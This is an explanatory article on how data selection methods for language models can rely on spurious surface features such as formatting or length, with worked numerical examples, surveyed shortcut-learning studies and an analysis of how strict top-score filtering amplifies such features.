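# Detecting whether data selection methods rely on spurious proxy features

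## Data selection, proxies and what makes a proxy spurious

Data selection is the step in machine learning where developers choose which of their collected examples a model will train on. For a language model, the examples are mostly documents, many of them from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) puts the archive at around 250 billion pages, with 3 to 5 billion added every month. Developers select data to get a better model, but also to save money, keep test questions out of the training set and reduce toxic text.

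A limited computing budget is often enough to force developers to select data. The developers of the language model A.X K2 had about 16.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than their computing budget and schedule allowed, so they trained on a subset, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). A well-chosen subset can also produce a better model than the whole collection does with the same amount of computation. In *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) fixed the training code, the amount of computation and a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images, and varied only which of those images and captions were used for training. Their best filter raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, by 6.9 percentage points over no filtering.

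Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) make a serious case in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that this advantage is temporary. They trained models on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, with and without five standard filters. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with 330 million parameters or more did best on the unfiltered sample after enough passes over the data. The researchers estimate that for a pool of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered data could overtake filtered data at around 10^30 arithmetic operations. That figure is extrapolated from samples of at most 10 billion tokens, and by this estimate selection would still be worthwhile for anyone using less computation.

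### How a selector works

A selection method has two parts, which Albalak and colleagues call the utility function and the selection mechanism. The utility function gives every example a score, and the selection mechanism uses the scores to decide which examples to keep. In the simplest case, the mechanism keeps an example x whenever its score s(x) is at least the cutoff τ. The pool is the full set of candidates before selection. A selector is any rule or model that scores the examples in a pool and keeps some of them, and the retention rate is the fraction it keeps.

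Retention rates differ widely. *OPEN-1B* (2026) kept roughly 25% of web documents by requiring a score of at least 3 for educational value on the scale of FineWeb-Edu, a public dataset with its own scoring model. DCLM-Baseline, another public dataset, keeps about 1% of Common Crawl, according to Mohri and colleagues. Developers also combine scores. *K2-Horizon* (2026) scored 7.75 billion web documents with three classifiers, sorted each score into 20 buckets and used each document's highest bucket to decide its tier. Under this rule, a feature that inflates any one of the three scores can be enough to promote a document.

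Selectors differ mainly in how they compute the score, and five families matter here.

- Quality classifiers are small, cheap models that grade web documents. Some learn to tell a trusted collection from ordinary web text, a design that Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*; others, FineWeb-Edu's among them, learn to reproduce the grades that a large language model gave to a sample of pages.
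- Image-text similarity scores apply to captioned images. The usual tool is CLIP, a model that converts images and texts into lists of numbers, with training that pulls an image and its own caption together; the score is the similarity of the two lists.
- Likelihood and judge scores serve mainly for fine-tuning data, the smaller sets of questions and answers that developers use after a model's general training. A likelihood score is commonly the average log-probability that a language model assigns to the tokens of an answer, while a judge score is a grade that a language model produces on request.
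- Influence scores estimate how a trained model's predictions would change if developers removed one example and trained again.
- Difficulty scores measure how hard an example is for a model, e.g., by counting how often the model learned it during training and then forgot it. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, separate this score from the policy that follows, since a developer may keep the hardest examples, the easiest or those in the middle.

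### Target properties and proxies

A selector's target property is what it is meant to find, such as quality, relevance or real influence on the model. Target properties are hard to observe. Judging quality requires a competent reader, and measuring an example's real influence requires a second training run without it. Surface features are properties, such as length, layout or the number of words two texts share, that are easy to measure without judging the target property. When a surface feature correlates with the target property, a selector can use the feature in its place, as a proxy.

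Some proxies are deliberate. One filter that Mohri and colleagues tested keeps a document only if it contains at least two occurrences of common English words from a list of eight, such as "the", "of" and "with". The filter is meant to be a simple way to remove junk text, not a judgement of quality, and it kept 50.4% of the tokens in their sample.

Selection methods can also rely on proxies that nobody chose. In *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) found that average log-probability, which developers use to find worked solutions that suit a model, systematically favours solutions with longer reasoning steps. Influence scores can have the same problem. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out that a training example may score highly because it shares a feature with the query that merely co-occurs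 with the property of interest.

Surface features are not always easy to separate from the target. The grading prompt behind FineWeb-Edu, which *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reproduces, bases the fourth of its five points partly on a clear and consistent writing style. A classifier whose scores rise with good style is therefore working partly as designed. Whether style counts as a surface feature depends on what the developer wants the documents for, and a developer who wants factual content has reason to treat it as one.

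### A pool of 1,000 documents

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 documents, 200 good and 800 poor. Encyclopedia formatting (a lead paragraph, section headings, a neutral tone) appears in 160 of the good documents and 160 of the poor ones.

| | Formatted | Unformatted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Poor | 160 | 640 | 800 |
| Total | 320 | 680 | 1,000 |

A selector that keeps every formatted document and rejects the rest cannot judge quality, but it looks successful on the usual evidence. It keeps 320 documents, of which 160 are good. That share of 50% is two and a half times the 20% expected from a random draw. However, the selector gives the same score to the 160 good formatted documents and the 160 poor ones, and it rejects 40 good documents because they lack headings.

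If the owners of the poor documents now reformat all of them without changing the content, the pool still holds 200 good documents and 800 poor ones. The selector keeps 960 documents, of which 160 are good, so the share of good documents falls to 16.7%, below the 20% expected from choosing at random. The 40 documents that the selector still rejects are all good. A developer who wanted only 320 documents and drew them at random from the 960 would expect about 53 good ones. The correlation between formatting and quality falls from 0.51 in the original pool to −0.41.

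The reformatting is realistic. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite web pages this way, which raised their scores from three real quality classifiers.

### Correlation and reliance

Over-representation of formatted documents in the selected subset is weaker evidence than it seems that a selector relies on formatting. A second selector that judged documents by their content and kept exactly the 200 good ones would select 160 with encyclopedia formatting. That is 80% of the subset, against 32% of the pool, even though the selector didn't use formatting.

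The two selectors differ in whether they rely on a surface feature. A selector relies on a surface feature if its score changes when that feature changes and the target property stays the same. Reformatting a poor document makes the formatting selector keep it, but the content-based selector still rejects it. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) formalizes this idea. Let x(z) be the document as it would be with the surface feature set to z and all else left fixed. A score s is counterfactually invariant to the feature if s(x(z)) = s(x(z′)) for every pair of values z and z′.

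The clause about the target property matters because some changes to a surface feature also change the substance. In an example from Veitch and colleagues, an enthusiastic customer may write a longer and more detailed review, which is more helpful to other shoppers. Cutting that review in half would remove information as well as length, so a lower score for the shorter version would not show that the selector relies on length.

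A feature can correlate with a label without affecting it, as Eisenstein (2022) shows with a toy model of restaurant reviews in *Informativeness and Invariance*. If reviewers like pizza, the word "pizza" correlates with praise, but replacing it with another subject usually leaves the sentence's sentiment unchanged. When reviews use negation, a word can also affect sentiment without correlating with it. Suppose half of the favourable reviews contain "is delicious" and half "isn't disappointing", while half of the unfavourable ones contain "is disappointing" and half "isn't delicious". "Delicious" is then equally common in favourable and unfavourable reviews, so it doesn't predict sentiment on its own, but swapping it for "disappointing" in any one sentence reverses that sentence's sentiment.

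A statistical check on selected data therefore cannot show by itself whether a selection method relies on a spurious proxy. A counterfactually invariant score must satisfy certain independence conditions, so a violation of the right condition is evidence that the score is not invariant. But *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes, 2023) proved that independence in the data places no bound on how far a predictor departs from invariance, so satisfying the conditions does not show that a score is invariant. Choosing the right condition also requires an assumption about what causes what.

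### When a proxy is spurious, and when it does harm

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if the two variables have no causal link. Machine learning researchers seldom use the word that way. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, read 287 papers and found four other meanings. The most common, in 44% of the papers, was that a correlation fails to generalize to new data. Others called a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task (36%), socially harmful (28%) or unlike what a human would use (18%). Only 4% relied on a causal definition.

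The causal definition is too broad for judging selectors. In Bell and Wang's example, high tides and bright nights occur together because the phase of the moon drives both. Neither causes the other, but a forecaster could still predict tides fairly well from moonlight, because the moon's effect on both is stable. Generalization is a more useful criterion. Under it, a proxy is spurious if its link to the target property fails when the data, the people writing it or its use changes. Applying this definition requires naming the change, which Bell and Wang complain that researchers rarely do. They observe that no rule can generalize to every possible distribution, so every correlation would count as spurious if the change were left unnamed. Encyclopedia formatting, for example, is a spurious proxy if the change is that people who write poor pages adopt that formatting. It would remain a crude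 but usable proxy if page layouts never changed.

Knowing where a correlation comes from helps in guessing how long it will last. Veitch and colleagues distinguish two non-causal sources. A common cause may produce both the feature and the target property, as when a site with paid editors publishes pages that are both accurate and tidy. The collection process may also create the link, as when a crawler happens to take its good pages from reference sites and its poor ones from forums. A link created by collection can vanish with the next crawl. One produced by a common cause tends to last longer, though writers' habits can shift. In the view of Veitch and colleagues, deciding which dependence is tolerable is a judgement about the particular application.

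Showing that a score relies on a proxy does not show that the reliance is harmful. The formatting selector relied entirely on formatting in the original pool and still raised the share of good documents from 20% to 50%. Something similar may happen in practice. Nait Saada and colleagues found that filtering with a quality classifier improves results on standard benchmarks, even though the "quality" it measures looks closer to similarity of style or subject. Reliance can also be harmless because it is weak. If a change of layout moves a score from 1.2 to 1.5 and the cutoff is 3, the training set stays the same.

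Good average figures can still hide a real loss. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a small and a large classifier trained on the same labels to pick out factual documents.

The small and large classifiers reached similar classification scores but ranked documents very differently. Adding the documents that the large classifier scored above 0.8 gave the most consistent gains on benchmarks, which means the small one had been rejecting valuable text. The comparison shows that two selectors can look equally accurate on labelled examples and still pick different training sets, but it does not establish that the small classifier relied on a surface feature.

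### Selectors that use shortcuts and models that learn them

A shortcut is a decision rule that uses a spurious feature, so it works on familiar data but fails elsewhere. This usage goes back to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann and colleagues, 2024) adds that a spurious correlation in the data leads to a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on it. In data selection, shortcuts can arise both in the selector's decisions about documents and in the decisions of the model later trained on those documents.

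A selector and a model trained on the data it selects do not necessarily rely on the same shortcut. The formatting selector picks 320 documents that all have the formatting, so a model trained on them to tell good documents from poor ones cannot use formatting to do it. A random draw from the original pool relies on no feature, but it keeps the correlation of 0.51, and a model trained on that sample could well learn to treat headings as a sign of quality.

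In experiments on image and text classification, Dharmasiri and colleagues also found that some selection methods, by favouring difficult examples, produced subsets with weaker spurious correlations than other methods, but that models trained on those subsets were not reliably more robust.

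## Why trained models settle on simple features: cases from images and text

Most selectors are trained models or use one, so whatever makes trained models rely on shortcuts can affect selectors too. Researchers have mostly studied the causes in ordinary classifiers, where the right answer is clearer.

### How data leave room for a shortcut

In their 2020 paper on shortcut learning, Geirhos and colleagues group the rules a model could learn by the data they work on. Many rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on new examples from the same source, which is ordinary overfitting. A shortcut works on both and fails only on systematically different data.

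Their toy example is a small network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. At least three rules fit these images: the object's shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) and the object's location. The network learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the objects appeared elsewhere. A test set with the original placement could not have revealed this, because all three rules give the same answers on it.

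Nothing in the training images marks shape as the intended rule. Any feature that separates the classes can reduce the training loss, and Geirhos and colleagues argue that collecting more data rarely helps, since even very large datasets contain systematic correlations. The rule the network learns depends on its architecture, loss function and training procedure as well as the data. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in an image, could not have used location here.

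The same problem arises when developers test a quality classifier only on held-out documents from the collections that supplied its training examples. High accuracy on those documents rules out overfitting, but a classifier that relies on a shortcut would also score well on them.

### Why the simpler feature comes first

Developers usually train classifiers by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, an example affects the weights in proportion to the probability that the model still gives to the wrong label. Once one feature is enough to classify an example confidently, that example has almost no further effect, so its other features gain little more weight. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation"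 for this effect. In one of its experiments, a network learned to separate cats from dogs in photographs where every dog had been brightened and every cat darkened. The network learned to use brightness and gave little weight to other features, and it was then tested on the original photographs.

A logistic regression with two features illustrates the process. It is trained on 100 documents, half good (y = 1) and half poor (y = −1). A content feature c always equals y. A layout feature f is either 3 or −3, and its sign matches y in 90 of the documents, 45 in each class. The larger scale of f represents a feature that is prominent in the input. The model computes s = w_f·f + w_c·c and gives a document the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)) of being good. Its loss on one document is log(1 + e^(−ys)). Each update adds the learning rate times the average of yf/(1 + e^(ys)) to w_f, and changes w_c in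 the same way with c in place of f.

Both weights start at zero. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first update raises w_c by 0.25 and w_f by 0.60. Since layout values are three times as large as content values, layout now contributes 1.80 to the score and content only 0.25. In the 90 documents where the two features agree, the probability of the wrong label drops from 0.50 to 0.11, so these documents now change the weights less than a quarter as much as they did in the first update. The last column below shows how large the content contribution would be if layout were absent.

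| Updates | Layout contribution | Content contribution | Content contribution without layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.87 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 1.69 | 0.94 | 1.55 |
| 20 | 1.44 | 1.50 | 2.22 |

For the first 19 updates, the model misclassifies all ten documents in which layout is misleading, even though content is a perfect feature. Content outweighs layout only at the twentieth update. The delay comes from the scale of the features; if layout took the values 1 and −1, content would outweigh it from the first update.

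Longer training fixes the problem in this example because the ten exceptions keep affecting the weight updates until the model classifies them correctly. A model with more inputs can memorize the exceptions and keep the shortcut. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) shows this with a linear model, 300 input dimensions and 1,000 training examples. The shortcut agreed with the label in 90% of the training examples but only 10% of the test examples, and its scale was ten times larger than normal. After 50,000 passes over the data, the training loss was around 10^(−9), but test accuracy was still below 50%. The model had used the shortcut for most examples and overfitted to the rest.

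*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves a related result for very wide networks, which behave approximately like linear models during training. Let z_j* be the trained network's response to feature j, and let s_i be the strength of feature i in the data. Feature i starves feature j if strengthening i weakens the final response to j, that is, if dz_j*/d(s_i²) < 0. The theorem shows that this happens when two features of unequal strength appear in the same examples. In the paper's experiment, a 500-unit network ignored one of its two inputs once the data points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes. The network still ignored that input with longer training, dropout or a different optimizer. The paper also notes that starvation can be useful, because ignoring weaker features prevents overfitting if the dominant feature remains reliable in new data.

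Researchers have defined "simple" in several ways. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) calls a feature simpler when a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to separate the classes using that feature alone. In its synthetic experiments, networks used only the simplest feature, even though the more complex ones also predicted the label. Randomizing the simplest feature reduced AUC (the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one) to 0.5, the same as guessing, while randomizing all the more complex features left it at 1.0.

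In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). When two features are correlated, even an ideal classifier may use the less predictive one, so they measured only the reliance beyond that level. In one experiment, the intended feature matched the label 90% of the time, while the shortcut matched it 85% of the time but was 64 times as strong in the input. Networks over-relied on the shortcut, and deeper networks did so more. In images where the colours of a circle and a square each predicted the label, a standard image network also favoured the larger object, even when its colour was less predictive.

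Hermann and colleagues found little of this bias in linear models, which seems to conflict with the linear model that kept its shortcut for 50,000 passes. The results probably differ because Hermann and colleagues used 3,200 examples and 100 input dimensions, which leaves less room for memorizing exceptions. Availability is not fully independent of predictivity. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the measured availability of a shortcut rose with its correlation to the label.

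These results give some reason to expect a quality score to rely on surface features. Headings and a formal tone appear throughout a document, while a factual error may occupy only one sentence. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists noise in the relevant features as another cause of shortcuts, and accuracy is harder to judge from a document's text than layout is.

### Backgrounds, hospitals and textures

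*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) tested whether animal classifiers depend on the places where they were trained. The study used 57,868 photographs from 20 camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by motion. A classifier trained on images from ten locations was tested on new photographs of the same kinds of animal. Its error rate was 19.06% on photographs taken at those locations on other days and 41.04% on photographs from nine new locations. The mix of species was too similar to explain the gap.

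Background is a likely cause of the higher error at new locations, but it may not be the only one. Cropping the images to the animals lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, so the error still more than doubled at new locations. Lighting and camera type also varied between sites, and a crop leaves some background around the animal. An example in the same paper illustrates the role of background more directly. A commercial tagging service recognized a cow in a pasture with 99% confidence, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included "Water" and "Beach" and no animal.

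The evidence is more complete in the medical case. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. A network trained on both sources reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from them, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana University.

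Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861, which explains much of the first figure. Within a single hospital, where that ranking is useless, the network's AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Another network could identify the hospital of origin for more than 99.9% of the images from either source. It used the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient, but removing them would not have hidden the source, since most regions of an image were each enough to identify an NIH scan.

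Zech and colleagues then varied the correlation between hospital and pneumonia. They assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, always with 5% pneumonia overall. With equal rates at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 at Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 internally and fell to 0.641 at Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that dataset contained only 39 positive cases. In the original data, recognizing the hospital had inflated the internal result of the network trained on both hospitals, but that network still scored higher at Indiana than networks trained on either hospital alone, which scored 0.725 and 0.756.

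Texture is the most disputed case. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) used 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When people named one of the two objects, they chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, chose the texture 77.9% of the time. After training on a version of ImageNet that replaced each picture's texture with the style of a random painting, the same architecture chose the shape 81% of the time. The preference therefore depended heavily on the training data.

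Later work questioned the test images because, in many of them, the texture also filled the background. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) found that the preference for texture rose with the amount of background texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) replaced the forced choice with a test that removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture, but only 28% when the researchers cut each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. People kept 76% under the same shuffling, and a ResNet-50 trained with a more modern recipe kept 62%.

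Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that shuffling may do more damage than smoothing. They used a fixed set of hand-designed image features to estimate how much each alteration reduces the separation between categories, then compared alterations that did similar damage. In this comparison, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from distorting shape. The question is still open, because the result depends on their damage estimate and they also replaced shuffling with a smoother distortion. Anyone who edits documents to test a selector faces the same difficulty, as with the shortened customer review in the first section.

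### Annotation artifacts, word overlap and length

The best-known language cases come from natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A single word should not settle the answer. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith counted the examples containing "nobody" in the training data of SNLI, a standard dataset for this task. They found 2,368 labeled "contradiction" and only 13 with another label.

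Researchers call such regularities annotation artifacts because they come from how people produced the data. The SNLI premises describe photographs, and workers wrote hypotheses to fit a requested label. Adding "nobody" is a quick way to contradict a description of people doing something. "Favorite" is a strong sign of the neutral label, probably because a photograph rarely shows what anyone likes best.

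In 2018 Gururangan and colleagues, and separately Poliak and colleagues, trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone. The correct label depends on how the hypothesis relates to the premise, yet these hypothesis-only baselines did much better on SNLI than guessing. The method extends to any task where one part of the input shouldn't be enough, including scoring data. A strong result shows that the dataset allows a shortcut, but not that a model given both sentences relies on it.

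HANS, a test set that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published in 2019, mainly tests whether models rely on the rule that a hypothesis follows from a premise if the premise contains all its words. The rule works well on standard datasets because they include few exceptions. HANS includes many, such as the pair "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge", which share every word but differ in meaning. Models that had done well on the usual test sets, including the language model BERT, mostly answered that the hypotheses in HANS followed from their premises. That answer is correct for half of HANS, but on the other half the models' accuracy was far below chance.

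Length can work the same way. In *Assessing the Impact of Sequence Length Learning on Classification Tasks*, Baillargeon and Lamontagne (2023) trained RoBERTa, a language model in the BERT family, to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative. They removed reviews from the training set so that negative ones were long and positive ones short, varying the overlap in length between the two groups. They then tested the model on reviews that followed this pattern and others that reversed it.

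| Overlap in length between the classes | Accuracy, same pattern | Accuracy, reversed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 88% (original data) | 98% | 97% |
| 80% | 99% | 89% |
| 50% | 99% | 43% |
| 25% | 100% | 19% |
| 0% | 100% | 0% |

With no overlap, the model made almost no use of the content of the reviews, although it had been pretrained on a great deal of text and the sentiment of a review is usually easy to recognize. Three other language models behaved the same way. Each figure comes from a single training run. Complete separation is rare in practice, so the intermediate rows are more relevant to selectors, since a trusted collection and a sample of web pages can easily differ in typical length but still overlap. At 50% overlap, a test set with the same imbalance as the training data would still have shown 99% accuracy.

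### Shortcuts in current language models

Most of these results come from models far smaller than current ones. Larger models still have the problem, but recent results are less uniform. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on data with deliberate spurious patterns. In one dataset, only the correct answers contained an irrelevant date. The pattern affected either 10% or 90% of the examples.

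Accuracy often fell at the higher level of contamination, most clearly when the spurious pattern was that every correct response read "no answer". In arithmetic it tended to stay level or rise slightly. Training by imitating correct answers gave higher accuracy on questions about a document (roughly 0.40 to 0.48, against 0.30 to 0.34 for methods that learn from preferred and rejected answers), while the preference methods did better in arithmetic. Shuieh and colleagues did not include a condition without any spurious pattern, so their experiments show the effect of more contamination but not its total effect.

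Researchers have also begun to measure which text features a language model uses when two of them fit the labels equally well. Like the image of a cat with elephant skin, their test puts the two features in conflict. In one case, they trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to separate Spanish computer code from English prose, then tested it on Spanish prose and English code. The model classified the test texts by language rather than by the presence of code. The researchers repeated this for hundreds of pairs drawn from 37 features and used the results to give each feature a strength score, much like a chess rating. The difference in scores correctly predicted which feature the fine-tuned model would use in 92.4% of pairs left out of the calculation.

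Spanish versus English and spelling with digits in place of letters were among the strongest features. False statements, harmful advice and flattery were among the weakest. In one test, a classifier that could have learned either emotional tone or truthfulness labelled a passage by its flat tone, even though every sentence was false. If quality classifiers behave similarly, those trained on labels in which accuracy correlates with style would tend to learn style rather than accuracy.

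Fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole model, gave rankings only partly similar to those from probes, which are small classifiers trained on the internal activations of a fixed model. Stating the intended feature in the prompt usually moved the fine-tuned model towards it but hardly affected the probes, which is a reason for caution with selectors that put a small classifier on top of a fixed model. However, a language model wrote most of the passages, and the features in each training set were perfectly correlated, which is an extreme case. Harmful advice also became a considerably stronger feature under fine-tuning with a 27-billion-parameter model.

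### Why balancing the data may not be enough

If a correlation in the data causes the shortcut, removing the correlation looks like the natural remedy. Serrano and colleagues tried this for thousands of words at once. They gave each training example i a weight q_i, chosen so that every label would have the same total weight among the examples containing a given word. For a word j and a task with K labels, the aim was

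Σ q_i·1[example i contains j and has label y] / Σ q_i·1[example i contains j] = 1/K

for every label y. No set of weights achieved this exactly, but the average deviation fell from 0.057 to 0.040 in SNLI, from 0.042 to 0.012 in QNLI, which pairs questions with possible answers, and from 0.154 to 0.047 in QQP, which pairs questions that may be duplicates. In a fourth dataset, where the imbalance was small to begin with, the procedure made it worse.

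To test whether a trained model still used the words, the researchers took those most strongly tied to each label and split the test examples containing them into two sets, depending on whether the example had the word's usual label. A model that had not learned the association should have the same error rate on both sets. The researchers then used a permutation test to calculate the probability that the model would do this much better on examples with the usual labels if its errors fell at random.

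Before reweighting, that probability was at most about 10^(−17) for every RoBERTa model trained on SNLI or QQP. After reweighting, it was still at most about 10^(−13) for SNLI and 10^(−5) for QQP. Pretraining on general text cannot fully explain the bias, because networks trained from scratch on the reweighted data also showed it. On QNLI, by contrast, the evidence of bias was weak for the RoBERTa models even before reweighting and disappeared afterwards, though it remained strong for the network trained from scratch.

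These probabilities show that a bias remains, but they don't measure its size, because even a small difference in accuracy produces a tiny probability when the test set is large. The SNLI result is less surprising than it first appears, because the reweighting removed only about 30% of the average imbalance, although it helped the words used in the test more than most. QQP is the stronger case because the bias was still easy to detect after about 70% of the imbalance was gone.

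Combinations of words may be part of the explanation. Balancing single words made pairs of adjacent words less balanced in all three datasets, and in SNLI the average deviation for pairs rose from 0.059 to 0.122. A model could recover the old association through such pairs. Another part may be that extra weight does not add variety. If "nobody" occurs in only 13 examples without the label "contradiction", increasing their weight still leaves the model with only 13 such examples to learn from. A large model can memorize them, as the linear model did with its exceptions.

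So a selector's finished score still needs testing, even if its training examples are balanced for length or vocabulary. It is also hard to know which features to test, since nobody can list every surface feature of a collection in advance. *UNMASK* (2026) automates part of that search. A language model reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns that recur but should not matter for the task. It writes each pattern as a short function that returns true or false for any text, so later tests can check exactly which texts contain it.

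## How keeping only the top scorers amplifies a surface feature

A trained selector's score may well depend partly on quality and partly on a surface feature. Keeping only the highest-scoring examples then raises both in the training set, and raises the surface feature more if it has the larger weight in the score.

### A score with two parts

Let q be a document's quality and a its amount of encyclopedia formatting, each measured in standard deviations from the pool's average. Suppose both are normally distributed and independent, so formatting carries no information about quality. Suppose also that the selector gives each document the score s = 0.6q + 0.8a.

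The squares of the weights add up to 1, so s also has a standard normal distribution. Among documents with a given score s, quality averages 0.6s and formatting 0.8s. If the selector keeps a fraction p of the pool by requiring s ≥ τ, the average score of the kept documents is λ = φ(τ)/p, where φ is the standard normal density. Their average quality is therefore 0.6λ and their average formatting 0.8λ. When p is 10%, τ is 1.28 and λ is 1.755.

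| Retention rate | Average quality | Average formatting | Correlation of quality and formatting among kept documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the pool) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.48 | 0.64 | −0.45 |
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.40 | −0.70 |
| 1% | 1.60 | 2.13 | −0.81 |
| 0.1% | 2.02 | 2.69 | −0.86 |

The ratio of the two averages stays at 4 to 3, but the gap between them widens from 0.16 standard deviations at 50% retention to 0.67 at 0.1%. Among the top 10%, about one document in ten has below-average quality, while fewer than one in fifty has below-average formatting. Even with a weight of only 0.3 on formatting and 0.95 on quality, the top 1% would average 0.80 standard deviations above the pool average in formatting.

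Stricter selection still improves quality in this example, but by less than if the selector scored quality alone. That selector would reach an average quality of 1.75 at 10% retention and 2.67 at 1%.

### Why the selected documents can mislead an audit

The last column of the table shows that, among the kept documents, the better-formatted ones tend to be lower in quality, even though quality and formatting are unrelated in the pool. This happens because the more formatting a document has, the less quality it needs to pass the cutoff.

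To derive the figure for 10% retention, let u = 0.8q − 0.6a, which is independent of s and has variance 1. Then q = 0.6s + 0.8u and a = 0.8s − 0.6u. Selecting on s leaves the distribution of u unchanged but reduces the variance of s from 1 to v = 1 + τλ − λ², or about 0.17. Among the kept documents, the covariance of q and a is 0.48v − 0.48 = −0.40, the variance of q is 0.36v + 0.64 = 0.70, and the variance of a is 0.64v + 0.36 = 0.47. Their correlation is −0.40/√(0.70 × 0.47), or −0.70.

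Statisticians call this effect Berkson's paradox, or collider bias. *Clarifying the causes of consistent and inconsistent findings in genetics* illustrates it with a university that admits applicants for academic ability, sporting ability or both. The two abilities correlate negatively among its students even if they are unrelated among applicants.

A developer who reads only the selected documents could therefore conclude that formatting signals poor content and penalize it, although it is unrelated to quality in the pool. The developer could also underestimate how closely the score follows formatting, because the selected documents cover only a narrow range of scores. The correlation between s and a is 0.80 in the pool but 0.48 in the top 10%.

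Adding rejected documents to the audit reduces both distortions. In psychiatric research, a diagnosis of depression can depend on the sum of a patient's symptom scores, so studying only depressed patients is much like auditing only documents above a cutoff. *The proportion of non-depressed subjects in a study sample* found that the share of non-depressed people strongly affects the measured relations between symptoms, and gives collider bias as the likely reason.

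The same negative correlation would appear if a were accuracy and q were clarity, and the developer wanted both, so it is not proof of a spurious proxy either.

### When stricter selection stops helping

Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people select or optimize for it. The law holds only weakly in the normal example. The correlation between score and quality falls from 0.60 in the pool to 0.29 in the top 10% and 0.23 in the top 1%, but average quality keeps rising as selection tightens.

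The outcome can be much worse if the score contains rare, extreme errors. Suppose a selector measures quality perfectly except in the 0.1% of documents that contain a certain phrase, which pushes their scores above all others. These documents are, on average, no better or worse than the rest of the pool.

| Retention rate | Share of kept documents with the phrase | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
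| 10% | 1% | 1.74 |
| 1% | 10% | 2.43 |
| 0.2% | 50% | 1.68 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0 |

At the strictest setting, the selector does no better than random selection. Rescaling the scores to a range such as 0 to 1 would not change this result, since the ranking would stay the same.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this result. They write the score as V + X, where V is the target property and X is the error. As the cutoff t grows, the average of V among the selected items returns to its average in the pool under these conditions:

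- V and X are independent, and V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, which means that P(X₁ + X₂ > x)/P(X > x) approaches 2 for two independent draws X₁ and X₂ of the error. Roughly, when the sum of two errors is very large, one of them accounts for nearly all of it.
- Extreme values of V are much rarer than extreme errors, so that t^k·P(V > t)/P(X > t) approaches 0 for some k > 1.

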